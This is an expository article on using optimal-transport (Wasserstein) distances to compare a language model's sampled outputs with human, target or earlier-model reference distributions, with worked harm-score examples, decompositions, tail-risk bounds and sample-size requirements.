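# Optimal-transport distances for comparing a language model's outputs with a reference distribution

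## Output distributions, averages and optimal transport

Optimal transport is a branch of mathematics that measures how far apart two probability distributions are by the least work needed to turn one into the other. It goes back to 1781, when Gaspard Monge asked how to move a pile of sand into a ditch with the least work. Mathematicians call these measures Wasserstein distances, and computer scientists often call them earth mover's distances. Statisticians have long used them in fields such as genomics and economics, and researchers now also use them to evaluate large language models. A language model can give many different answers to one prompt. Most evaluations score the answers one at a time and report the average, whereas a Wasserstein distance compares the whole collection with a reference collection, such as people's answers to the same question.

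### From a prompt to a distribution

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. A decoding procedure then picks the next token, usually by a random draw. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, describes the finished text as a sample from a distribution that depends on the context and the decoding settings. This distribution, called the model's output distribution, gives the probability of each possible response to a prompt at stated sampling settings. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible responses that are only 20 tokens long.

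The sampling settings belong in the definition because they change which responses are possible. Temperature sharpens or flattens the token probabilities, so that a low value favors the most likely tokens and a high value makes rare ones more likely. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that temperature alone leaves every token with some positive probability. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold, typically 0.9 to 0.95. Both methods set the probability of every other token to zero. An evaluator looking for rare harmful outputs could therefore reach different but correct conclusions about the same model under top-p and under plain temperature sampling.

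Users of the strongest commercial models no longer have these controls. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove temperature, top-p and any request for token probabilities whenever the model reasons before it answers, and GPT-6 Astra always does. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k. Token probabilities would be of limited use with such models anyway, because a reasoning model's final answer depends on the intermediate steps it writes first. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) warns that probabilities conditioned on the prompt alone may therefore not reflect how often each answer appears.

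The remaining option is to send the same prompt many times and keep the answers. These answers are a finite sample from a distribution whose formula nobody can write down, so any distance computed from them has sampling error.

Raw responses often have to be converted into outcomes before they can be counted. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) ask models to draw from stated distributions. They then use a parser, a small program, to extract the outcome from each response. The probability of an outcome is the total probability of all the responses that state it. Responses with no valid outcome go into a separate category, which has probability zero under the target distribution. If these responses were dropped instead, a model that often fails to answer properly would look better than it is.

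### What an average leaves out

To compute a mean-based metric, an evaluator scores each output and averages the scores. Accuracy and the harm rate are both mean-based metrics. For accuracy, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) uses finer scores from reward models (networks that output a single quality number for a response), language models that act as judges, and perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a fixed language model. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a typical procedure, in which GPT-4o-mini rates each sampled response from 0 to 50 for following the instruction and from 0 to 50 for quality. The paper reports the average total.

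Suppose a judge scores answers to one risky prompt for harmfulness, from 0 to 10. Five answers from last month's version of a model score 3, 2, 4, 3 and 3, and five from the new version score 0, 9, 1, 2 and 3. Both sets average 3, but the old version's answers are all mildly harmful, while the new version's are mostly less harmful, with one near the top of the scale. A team deciding whether to release the new version would want to know about this difference, which the average doesn't show.

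Averages can fail in a second way, which is harder to fix. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a model writes biographies of made-up historical figures, it names most of them "Elara". Each biography might deserve full marks on its own. Ten biographies of ten quite different people might also each deserve full marks, and then the two sets would have identical scores. In the harm example, averaging discarded information that the individual scores contained, but here the individual scores never contained it, so no comparison of scores can recover the difference.

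Reif and colleagues also interviewed thirteen researchers who work with language models. They cared about the average output, the spread, the points where outputs diverge, and the outliers, which were "rare but disproportionately important for reliability and safety". One had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times in ChatGPT, to find behavior that a few tries would miss.

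### Giving answers a distance from one another

Every transport distance is defined using a ground cost, the chosen distance between two individual outputs. Text has no built-in ground cost, but an evaluator can supply one in two ways.

The simpler way is to assign a number to each output and use the difference between two numbers as the ground cost. Sometimes the number already exists. OpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys, assigns every answer option a position, and *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) uses those positions for the ground cost. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026), the number is a test result, such as how many digits a person or a model can recall without error. For free text, researchers have to choose what to count. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026)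 counts grammatical features. For one writing prompt, the text from Google's Gemma 12B contained ten attributive adjectives, compared with two in the human text.

The other way is to use an embedding. A neural network assigns each text a vector so that texts of similar meaning lie close together, and the ground cost is the distance between vectors. This suits answers that have no natural order. For example, one question in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* asks people to name something people read besides books. "Newspapers" and "magazines" should be close together and far from "palms", but no single scale would arrange them this way. An embedding also depends on assumptions about which differences matter. Two stories with the same plot and different names may be close together in one embedding and far apart in another, and as Reif and colleagues observe,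 natural language has no agreed units of variation that could settle which differences should count. *Sample Transform Cost-Based Training-Free Hallucination Detector for Large Language Models* (2026) treats a response as a cloud of token vectors instead of reducing it to one vector.

### Couplings and the Wasserstein distance

Monge's version of the problem sends everything at one location to a single destination, which can make the task impossible. *Statistical Optimal Transport* (Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2024) gives the example of a distribution with all its probability at 0 and a target with half at −1 and half at 1. Producing the target requires splitting the probability at 0, which Monge's version doesn't allow. In 1942 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich allowed the probability at a point to split, and his version is the one used today.

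His solution relies on a coupling, a plan that says how much probability moves from each point of one distribution to each point of the other. Let the first distribution, μ, give probability pᵢ to the output xᵢ, and let the second, ν, give probability qⱼ to the output yⱼ. A coupling is then a table of non-negative numbers Pᵢⱼ, the amounts that move from xᵢ to yⱼ. Row i must add up to pᵢ, so that all the probability at xᵢ goes somewhere, and column j must add up to qⱼ, so that yⱼ receives exactly what it needs. With d for the ground cost, the Wasserstein distance of order p is

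$$W_p(\mu,\nu)=\left(\min_{P}\ \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, d(x_i,y_j)^p\right)^{1/p},\qquad p\ge 1.$$

For p = 1 this is the average distance that probability moves under the optimal plan. It has the same units as the ground cost, so on a harm scale from 0 to 10, a W1 of 2 means that probability moves two points on average. For p = 2 the formula squares each distance before averaging and then takes the square root, which gives long moves more weight. Suppose two models behave identically except that one gives an answer ten units from the usual one one percentage point more often. A formula in Chewi and colleagues for distributions on two points gives a W1 of 0.1 and a W2 of 1. The choice of p therefore determines how much a rare, large difference counts.

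When d is a proper distance, so is Wp. It is zero only if the two distributions coincide, it is the same in both directions, and the distance between two distributions is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. Panaretos and Zemel (2018), in *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances*, point out that any valid coupling gives an upper bound on Wp, because Wp is defined as a minimum over couplings.

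### The one-dimensional case, worked by hand

Finding an optimal coupling generally takes a computer, but it is easy for samples of single numbers. If both samples contain the same number of equally weighted points, some one-to-one pairing is always optimal, so no point's weight needs to be split. If the points are also single numbers, an optimal pairing matches the smallest with the smallest, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on.

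Take the harm scores again. Sorting both sets gives these pairs:

| Rank | Last month's version | New version | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 9 | 5 |

The distances add up to 10, and dividing by five gives W1 = 2, even though the averages are equal. Half of that total comes from the one answer that scored 9. For W2, the squared distances add up to 34, their average is 6.8, and the square root is about 2.6. Pairing the scores in the order in which they first appeared (3 with 0, 2 with 9, 4 with 1, 3 with 2, 3 with 3) is also a valid plan, but it is not optimal, because its distances add up to 14, or 2.8 on average.

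W1 also has a second reading, as an area. The cumulative curve F(t) of a distribution gives the share of outputs that score t or less, and

$$W_1(\mu,\nu)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left|F_\mu(t)-F_\nu(t)\right|dt.$$

In the example, the two curves differ by 0.2 between 0 and 1, by 0.4 between 1 and 3, by 0 between 3 and 4, and by 0.2 between 4 and 9, where the difference comes from the outlier. The area between them is 0.2 + 0.8 + 0 + 1.0 = 2, as before.

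The area formula works directly on percentages and does not require samples of equal size. For survey options in a fixed order, *ChronoCulture* (2026) multiplies the gap between the two cumulative shares at each option by the spacing to the next option and adds up the results. It then divides by the length of the scale, so that questions with four and seven options are comparable. For orders other than 1, the sorting rule extends to quantiles, so Wp compares the median of one distribution with the median of the other, the 90th percentile with the 90th percentile, and so on at every level. Sliced Wasserstein distances are attractive because the one-dimensional case is easy to compute. They average many one-dimensional distances over projections of high-dimensional data, as *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (Nguyen, 2025) describes.

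### Total variation and Kullback–Leibler divergence

Two older measures compare distributions without any ground cost. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that the two distributions give each outcome. It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the largest gap between the probabilities that they assign to any one set of outcomes. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution Q from a reference P is the average, over outcomes that P generates, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

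$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

KL divergence is not symmetric, and it becomes infinite if Q gives zero probability to something that P can produce. Researchers often report it alongside a transport distance. For example, *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) applies KL and W1 to ratings from 0 to 4 by humans and models.

Such a rating scale shows what the older measures leave out. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 4 ("strongly agree"), 60% of people choose 3 ("agree") and 10% choose each of the other options. Model A puts 60% on "strongly agree" and model B puts 60% on "strongly disagree", with 10% on each of the other options in both cases.

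| | Total variation | KL from the human answers | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (mostly "strongly agree") | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.5 |
| Model B (mostly "strongly disagree") | 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.5 |

Model A exaggerates the majority view and model B reverses it, yet both models have the same total variation and the same KL. Both measures compare probabilities outcome by outcome, so shuffling the outcome labels would not change them. W1 is three times as large for model B, because it moves half the probability by three steps, while model A moves the same half by one.

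Total variation is itself a transport cost. Chewi and colleagues obtain it from Kantorovich's problem by setting the cost to 1 between any two different points, however far apart, and 0 for staying put. This ground cost works well for the two faces of a coin but badly for free text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) note in *Model Equality Testing* that a small sample of long completions may contain no exact duplicates. If two such samples have no completion in common, the total variation between them is 1, its maximum, and the KL divergence is infinite, even if both came from the same model and every answer in one has a close paraphrase in the other.

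The advantage of W1 in the table depends on how the options are spaced. Scoring them 0 to 4 assumes that the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" is as large as the step from "neutral" to "agree", and a different spacing would change both figures. Total variation doesn't require this assumption, which is a reason to report it as well when there are few options.

### Four kinds of reference

The reference distribution is whatever an evaluator compares the outputs with, and its choice decides what a distance means.

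Comparing a model's answers with human answers tests whether the model responds as a population does. People also differ from one another, so a distance of zero is not a realistic standard. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* therefore holds back a separate group of participants and measures how well one group of people matches another. Comparing a model's prose with held-out text, meaning human writing that the model did not train on, tests whether it has the same range of features as human prose. A model could match a population's opinions without matching its writing style, or the reverse.

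*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) tests whether a model can sample on request. It asks models for random numbers from named statistical distributions and computes W1 between the cumulative curves of the samples and the target. The target is known exactly, so there is no doubt about whether the reference is representative, but few users ask models to do this task.

The last kind of reference is another model, usually an earlier version of the same one, and the comparison shows how a change affected the outputs. Gao and colleagues used Meta's published Llama weights as their reference and tested 31 commercial services that offered those models. They used maximum mean discrepancy, a distance based on average pairwise similarities, and found that 11 of the services had a different output distribution. For questions about training, the natural reference is the base model, which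 has only learned to predict text. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) makes this comparison and concludes that later training amplifies a tendency to repeat one answer. A large distance from the base model is not necessarily bad, because developers train a model further in order to change its outputs, for example to make it refuse dangerous requests.

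Post-training is everything that follows the base model. It often begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. In preference optimization, the model learns from pairs of responses in which a person or another model preferred one; direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. Safety fine-tuning is any part of post-training that aims to make the model refuse or avoid harmful outputs. Standard post-training rewards score each response on its own, as Arabi and colleagues point out, so RL increases the average score.

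## What the distance registers that an average does not

An evaluator who uses a mean-based metric usually has to choose one score before looking at the outputs. W1 instead equals the largest gap in averages that any score in a whole family could produce. From this, one can work out when W1 captures more than an average does and when it only repeats one.

### The largest gap in averages

A score f is 1-Lipschitz if its values for two outputs never differ by more than the ground cost between them. On a harm scale from 0 to 10, the harm score itself is 1-Lipschitz, and so is its distance from 3. The square of the harm score is not, because it rises by 19 between 9 and 10. Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality is the result that

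$$W_1(\mu,\nu)=\max_{f\ \text{1-Lipschitz}}\left(\mathbb{E}_\mu f-\mathbb{E}_\nu f\right),$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\mu f$ is the average of f over outputs drawn from μ. Panaretos and Zemel trace duality results of this kind back at least to a 1958 paper by Kantorovich and Rubinstein.

Half of the proof is short. For pairs (X, Y) drawn from any coupling of μ and ν, the gap in averages is the average of f(X) − f(Y). Because f is 1-Lipschitz, this gap cannot exceed the average of d(X, Y). This holds for every coupling, including the one with the smallest average distance, which is W1. So the gap for any 1-Lipschitz score is at most W1, and the gap for a score that changes up to L times as fast as d is at most L times W1.

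The other half has to find a score that reaches the limit. Chewi and colleagues prove that W1 equals this limit for vectors of any dimension. On a single scale, it is possible to build the score by hand. Integration by parts gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu f-\mathbb{E}_\nu f=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} f'(t)\,\bigl(F_\nu(t)-F_\mu(t)\bigr)\,dt.$$

Let f have slope 1 where F_ν is the higher cumulative curve and slope −1 where F_μ is higher. The integral then equals the total area between the curves, which is W1.

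For the two model versions whose harm scores both averaged 3, this recipe produces the distance from 3. Last month's scores (2, 3, 3, 3 and 4) are on average 0.4 away from 3, and the new scores (0, 1, 2, 3 and 9) are on average 2.4 away. The gap is 2, the same as W1. The team could therefore have found the difference with an average, if they had thought to average the distance from 3. With W1, they don't need to choose that measure beforehand. But nobody can claim that W1 detects differences no average could, because whenever W1 is large, the average of some well-chosen score differs just as much.

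Many safety metrics are not Lipschitz. Suppose a harm rate is the share of answers that score 5 or more, and half of a model's answers rise from 4.9 to 5.1. W1 is 0.1, but the harm rate rises by 50 percentage points. Embeddings can have the same problem, for instance if adding "not" to an instruction reverses its meaning but barely moves its vector. A small W1 therefore guarantees small changes only in scores that vary smoothly with the ground cost.

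### When W1 only repeats the mean

A yes/no score has two values, so probability can move only from one to the other. If one version of a model refuses 90% of risky prompts and the next refuses 84%, W1 is 0.06, which is just the gap in refusal rates. The same goes for accuracy on questions marked right or wrong.

Finer scores can behave in this way too. One distribution is stochastically larger than another if, at every threshold, at least as large a share of its outputs lies above the threshold. Its cumulative curve then never rises above the other curve. The difference between the curves keeps the same sign throughout, and the area between them equals the gap in means. Sauerberg (2026), in *The Wasserstein Distance for Mortality Comparisons*, works out the general case for ages at death. Let P be the area between the curves where the first is higher, and N the area where the second is higher.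 The gap in means is |P − N| and W1 is P + N, so

$$W_1(\mu,\nu)=|m_\mu-m_\nu|+2\min(P,N),$$

where m stands for the mean. In the harm example both areas are 1. They cancel in the mean and add up in W1.

How much the second term matters depends on the data. Sauerberg compared 69,188 pairs of populations using life tables for 1990 to 2020. The survival curves, which give the share of people still alive at each age, crossed in 59.8% of the pairs. But the reversals were usually very small, so in most cases the gap in life expectancy captured nearly the whole difference. Sauerberg also proposes reporting the share of W1 that cancels out in the mean, 2 min(P, N)/W1. With areas of 2.10 and 0.90, W1 is 3.00, the gap in means is 1.20 and the share is 0.60. This share seems useful for evaluating language models too, because a value near 0 means that W1 adds almost nothing to the gap in means.

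### A collapse and a shift with the same W1

Suppose people's answers to a survey question are spread evenly over the options 1 to 5, and a model always answers 3. The model's diversity has collapsed completely, but both averages are 3. Only one coupling exists, because every human answer must be matched to 3. The distances are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, so W1 = 6/5 = 1.2. The squared distances average 2, so W2 is √2, or about 1.41. Whenever a model gives only the reference mean, W1 is the mean absolute deviation of the reference and W2 is its standard deviation.

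Suppose a second model reproduces the full human spread but places every answer 1.2 higher, on a scale that allows fractions. All of the probability moves by 1.2, so W1 is again 1.2, the same as for the first model, which lost all the variety in the human answers. Resin, Wolffram and colleagues (2024) note more generally in *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances* that a single distance measures the size of a difference but does not show whether it lies in location or in dispersion.

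Reporting the gap in means next to W1 distinguishes these two models, but it can't identify a collapse, because swapping the model's distribution with the reference leaves W1 unchanged. If people always answered 3 and a model spread its answers evenly over 1 to 5, the gap in means would again be 0 and W1 would again be 1.2, but the model would have too much variety. To tell too much variety from too little, the evaluator also needs a measure such as the dispersion ratio, which is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of the reference. It is 0 for the model that always answers 3 and 1 for the model that shifts every answer.

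### Mean, spread and shape

For scores on a single scale, squared W2 splits exactly into three parts. Let X and Y be the values that the optimal coupling pairs, quantile by quantile, so that squared W2 is the average of (X − Y)². The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance:

$$W_2^2=(m_\mu-m_\nu)^2+\operatorname{Var}(X-Y).$$

With σ for a standard deviation and ρ for the correlation between the paired quantiles, the variance of X − Y is σ_μ² + σ_ν² − 2ρσ_μσ_ν. Rearranging gives

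$$W_2^2=\underbrace{(m_\mu-m_\nu)^2}_{\text{mean}}+\underbrace{(\sigma_\mu-\sigma_\nu)^2}_{\text{spread}}+\underbrace{2\sigma_\mu\sigma_\nu(1-\rho)}_{\text{shape}}.$$

The shape term vanishes if one distribution is a shifted and stretched copy of the other, as with any two normal distributions. It is positive if, for example, one distribution is more skewed or has more peaks. In the examples so far, the parts are:

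| | Mean | Spread | Shape | Squared W2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model always answers 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Every answer 1.2 higher | 1.44 | 0 | 0 | 1.44 |
| Harm scores, old and new version | 0 | 6.4 | 0.4 | 6.8 |

The split shows that nearly all of the difference between the two sets of harm scores is extra spread.

A difference in shape alone can be large. Yang and Chen (2026), in *Wasserstein Target Diagram for Model Evaluation*, drew a reference sample of 10,000 values from a gamma distribution, which is skewed to the right, with mean 4 and standard deviation 2. They then compared larger samples from other distributions with it. These are four of their nine comparisons:

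| Comparison sample | Gap in means | W2 after removing the gap in means |
|---|---|---|
| Same gamma distribution | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| Same distribution, moved up by 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Normal distribution, mean 4, standard deviation 2 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| Two equal peaks, mean 4, standard deviation 1.58 | −0.02 | 0.85 |

The normal sample would pass a check of its mean and standard deviation, even though it is about ten times as far from the reference distribution as a fresh sample from that distribution. For the two-peaked sample, the smaller standard deviation accounts for only about a quarter of the squared distance, and shape accounts for the rest. A model that portrays a population as two opposed camps, when most people are somewhere in between, would produce this kind of difference.

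Yang and Chen plot each comparison as a point. Its height is the gap in means, and its horizontal distance from the center is what remains of W2 after that gap is removed. The point is left of center if the evaluated distribution has the smaller standard deviation and right of center if it has the larger one. The plot makes it easy to tell a shift from other changes, but it can mislead about spread. The normal sample lies well to the left, at −0.46, although its distribution has the same standard deviation as the reference. It is on the left because of a small sampling difference, and it is far from the center because its distribution has a different shape. Anyone using the diagram to look for lost diversity would also need the two standard deviations.

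Biologists already use the split of W2 into mean, variance and shape to interpret test results. Schefzik, Flesch and Goncalves (2021), in *Fast identification of differential distributions in single-cell RNA-sequencing data with waddR*, test whether a gene's activity differs between two groups of cells. They use W2 because standard methods miss many meaningful differences, and then report how much each part contributes to the distance.

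W1 can also be split exactly into shift and dispersion. Resin and colleagues compare the central intervals of two distributions, such as the ranges that hold the middle 50% or the middle 90% of each. They count differences in width as dispersion and the remaining displacement as shift, then add up each over all intervals. For the harm scores, their formulas divide the W1 of 2 into 1.8 for greater dispersion and 0.2 for a downward shift. There is a shift even though the means are equal, because the median fell from 3 to 2.

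The method also measures gains and losses of spread separately. In one example, a uniform distribution from −1.6 to 1.6 is wider than a standard normal distribution in the middle but has no tails. The two dispersion parts are 0.065 and 0.063, in opposite directions. The dispersion ratio would be 0.92, which suggests a slight loss of variety but does not show that the tails are missing.

For embeddings, squared W2 can be separated less fully. Chewi and colleagues note that the squared distance between the two mean vectors still splits off in any number of dimensions. But the remainder no longer divides into one gap in spread and one shape term, since the outputs may spread out more than the reference in some directions and less in others. This remainder can mix lost diversity with changed content, which is why researchers often measure fidelity and diversity separately for text.

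Pooling also loses information. *Basic statistics for distributional symbolic variables* (Irpino and Verde, 2011) discusses pulse measurements from several people. If an analyst pools the measurements, their mean and variance don't depend on which person each one came from. The same can happen with prompts. Suppose human answers to each of five questions are spread evenly over 1 to 5, while a model always answers 1 to the first question, 2 to the second, and so on up to 5. The pooled human and model answers have the same distribution, so W1 is 0. Computed question by question, W1 is 2, 1.4, 1.2, 1.4 and 2, an average of 1.6. To detect this difference, the evaluator has to compute the distance for each prompt before averaging.

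### Rare outputs and the choice of p

Sensitivity to extremes is one of the main reasons to consider a transport distance for safety work, but W1 has less of it than one might expect. Suppose that a fraction e of a model's outputs moves a distance D and nothing else changes. If the outputs have only two possible values, then

$$W_1=eD,\qquad W_p=D\,e^{1/p}.$$

In other cases these values are upper limits, because moving only the affected outputs is a valid coupling but not always the optimal one. If one answer in a thousand goes from 0 to 10 on the harm scale, then e = 0.001 and D = 10, which gives a W1 of 0.01, a W2 of 0.32 and a W4 of 1.78.

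The W1 of 0.01 equals the rise in the average harm score. When a few answers get much worse and the rest stay the same, the new distribution is stochastically larger than the old one, and W1 equals the gap in means. Tests of stochastic dominance check for this ordering directly. So for the simplest kind of tail failure, W1 is no more sensitive than the average. It was more sensitive in the earlier harm example only because other answers had become milder, which offset the extreme one in the average.

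W2 is about 32 times as large as W1 here. A W2 of 0.32 alone doesn't prove that there is a problem in the tail, because W2 would be the same if every answer became 0.32 points worse. W1 would then also be 0.32, so comparing the two distances helps distinguish the cases. If all the affected outputs move equally far, their fraction is (W1/W2)², which gives 0.001 for the rare failure and 1 for the general drift. With a mixture of changes, the ratio is only a rough guide to how concentrated they are.

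Raising p further gives rare outputs more weight, but the result then depends on a few sampled answers. A failure that occurs in one in a thousand answers has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 1,000, and no choice of p can detect failures that aren't in the sample.

For scores without an upper limit, such as financial losses, the choice of p also affects what a small distance guarantees. If one output in a million moves by 1,000, W1 is only 0.001, but W2 is 1 and the variance can rise by about 1. Panaretos and Zemel state that convergence in Wp implies convergence of the average p-th power, so when distributions converge in W2, their variances also converge.

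The ground cost matters as much as p, because it determines D. Many embedding models scale their vectors to length 1, so no two texts can be more than 2 apart. A failure in one output per thousand therefore adds at most 0.002 to W1 and 0.063 to W2. The actual increase may be much smaller, for instance if a dangerous answer differs from a safe one only in the dose of a drug. If an evaluator stretches the harm scale so that the worst category counts as 1,000 instead of 10, the same failure would raise W1 to 1. This may be a reasonable way to express how bad the worst outcomes are, but the added sensitivity comes from the evaluator's judgment of severity, and stretching the scale would raise the average score just as much.

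There is also a ceiling on W1 that holds for any kind of change. Leave the probability that two distributions share where it is, and move only the rest, which is their total variation. No part of it travels farther than the diameter, the largest distance between any two outputs, so

$$W_1\le \text{diameter}\times\text{total variation}.$$

Chewi and colleagues prove the bound for general p, in which total variation is raised to the power 1/p. Under the W1 bound, a change to one output in a thousand on a ten-point harm scale produces a W1 of at most 0.01. The bound is often loose for larger changes. The model that always answers 3 has a total variation of 0.8 from the human answers, and the diameter is 4, so the bound is 3.2, but W1 is actually 1.2.

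### The worst 1% of outputs

Expected shortfall, also called conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average score within the worst fraction a of outputs. On a harm scale, where high scores are bad, it is the average of the quantiles above 1 − a. The gap in expected shortfall between two distributions is therefore

$$\frac1a\left|\int_{1-a}^{1}\bigl(F_\mu^{-1}(u)-F_\nu^{-1}(u)\bigr)\,du\right|\le\frac1a\int_0^1\left|F_\mu^{-1}(u)-F_\nu^{-1}(u)\right|du=\frac{W_1}{a},$$

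where F⁻¹(u) is the quantile at level u. Prashanth and Bhat (2019), in *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates*, obtain the same bound from duality. They write expected shortfall as a minimum over thresholds, using the average amount by which scores exceed each threshold. That excess is a 1-Lipschitz score, so its average can differ by at most W1.

The bound is weak for small tails. On a scale from 0 to 10, a W1 of only 0.02 allows the average of the worst 1% to differ by 2 points. This happens if each of the worst 1% of answers becomes 2 points worse and the rest stay the same, which gives a W1 of exactly 0.02. Liu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust distortion riskmetrics under Wasserstein ambiguity*, study the worst value a risk measure can take within a given distance of a reference distribution. For expected shortfall, the worst case raises every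 score in the tail by the same amount and leaves the other scores unchanged.

Liu and colleagues' formula for general p replaces W1/a with Wp/a^(1/p), so the limit for W2 is W2/√a. Either limit can be the tighter one. For the five harm scores, the worst 20% is a single answer, which went from 4 to 9. The W1 limit on this gap of 5 is 10, and the W2 limit is 5.8. For the one-in-a-thousand failure, the average of the worst 1% rises by 1 if all the answers previously scored 0. The W1 limit on this rise is exactly 1, and the W2 limit is 3.2. An evaluator who has computed both distances can use the smaller limit.

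A small W1 limits changes in percentiles less tightly than changes in expected shortfall, the average of the worst outcomes. For a reference spread uniformly between 0 and 1, Liu and colleagues' results imply that a W1 of 0.02 can raise the median by 0.2 but the average of the worst half by at most 0.04. A team that reports the 99th percentile of a harm score therefore can't assume that a small transport distance keeps that percentile stable.

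*On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) derives the expected-shortfall bound for scores on any space with a distance, so the bound also applies to text embeddings. If harm scores differ by at most L times the distance between embeddings, the gap in expected shortfall is at most L·W1/a. However, L is hard to know. If two texts with almost identical embeddings can receive very different harm scores, L is too large for the bound to be useful.

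Even on a plain numerical scale, sampling noise can make the distance too large to give a useful guarantee. To ensure that the average of the worst 1% rises by no more than half a point, W1 would have to be at most 0.005, or W2 at most 0.05. In one of Yang and Chen's simulations, two samples of 1,000 values from the same normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 2, had a W2 of 0.17. That distance would allow the average of the worst 1% to differ by up to 1.7, although the two distributions were identical.

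## How many samples a comparison needs

Evaluators see only samples from an output distribution. On average, the Wasserstein distance between two sets of samples is larger than the distance between the distributions they came from. For answers on a single scale, a few thousand samples usually make this excess small. In an embedding space, even the largest practical number of samples may not be enough, so evaluators often use related measures that need fewer samples but lose some information.

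### Why two identical models seem to differ

Suppose a model refuses a risky prompt half the time, and an evaluator takes two samples of 100 answers from it. One sample might contain 47 refusals and the other 54, which gives a W1 of 0.07 even though the true distance is zero. W1 here is the absolute gap between the two refusal rates, so positive and negative errors don't cancel, and over many repetitions it averages about 0.056. This average distance between two samples from the same distribution is the floor. With 400 answers in each sample, the floor falls to 0.028.

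W2 is more sensitive than W1 to rare outputs, but it also has a higher noise floor. On a yes/no outcome, W2 is the square root of the gap between the two "yes" rates. When the two distributions are the same, it still averages about 0.22 with 100 answers and 0.15 with 400. Halving this floor takes 16 times as many answers, compared with four times for W1. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) shows more generally that if a distribution has finitely many possible values, the error in Wp shrinks like n to the power −1/(2p), where n is the number of samples.

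For harm scores spread evenly from 0 to 10, the floor for W1 is about 4.4/√n, or 0.44 with 100 answers from each model and 0.14 with 1,000. Guaranteeing that the average of the worst 1% rises by at most half a point requires a W1 of 0.005 or less. To get the floor that low, an evaluator would need nearly 800,000 answers from each model.

In an embedding space, the floor can reverse a ranking. Suppose each reference answer lies about 1 from a central answer and any two lie about 1.41 apart, as happens with points scattered at random in many dimensions. A model that always gives the central answer has a W1 of about 1 from a reference sample. A second sample from the reference itself has a W1 of about 1.41 from the first, unless it is enormous. By raw distance, the model that gives only one answer is therefore a better match than the second reference sample.

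An evaluator can avoid this mistake by measuring the floor. The simplest way is to split the reference answers at random into two halves, compute the distance between them, and repeat with many splits. The comparison with the model should use samples of the same size as the halves, because the floor depends on sample size. With answers from 200 people, the evaluator would compare 100 of those answers with 100 from the model. Splitting the model's answers instead would not work, because a collapsed model has a floor of nearly zero.

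### Convergence rates and dimension

How fast the floor falls depends on how many dimensions the outputs fill. *Dimension-free Convergence Rate in Sliced Wasserstein Distance for Empirical Measures* (Wang, 2026) lists the rates at which the error shrinks for independent samples drawn uniformly from a cube. The error is the distance between a sample of size n and the distribution it came from. The last column follows from the rates.

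| Dimensions | Error shrinks like | Samples needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |
| 2 | n^(−1/2) × √log n | slightly more than 4 times |
| 3 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| 5 | n^(−1/5) | 32 times |
| 10 | n^(−1/10) | 1,024 times |
| 20 | n^(−1/20) | about 1 million times |

The rates are slow in high dimensions because a sample represents a distribution well only if most of the probability lies close to some sampled point. Halving the distance to the nearest point takes twice as many evenly spaced points on a line, but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions. On a line, the rate is n^(−1/2) because random error in the cumulative distribution function limits accuracy more than the spacing between points does.

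For any bounded distribution in d > 2 dimensions, the W1 error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/d). It shrinks no faster than that if the distribution has a density, meaning that it fills the space instead of lying on a thinner surface. Weed and Bach prove that this lower limit on the error holds for any set of n points, even one chosen to represent the distribution as well as possible, so better sampling can't remove it.

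They also prove that the distance between a sample and its distribution is rarely far from its average. Estimates from repeated runs in an embedding space may therefore agree closely and still all be much too high, so narrow error bars are not evidence that the floor is small.

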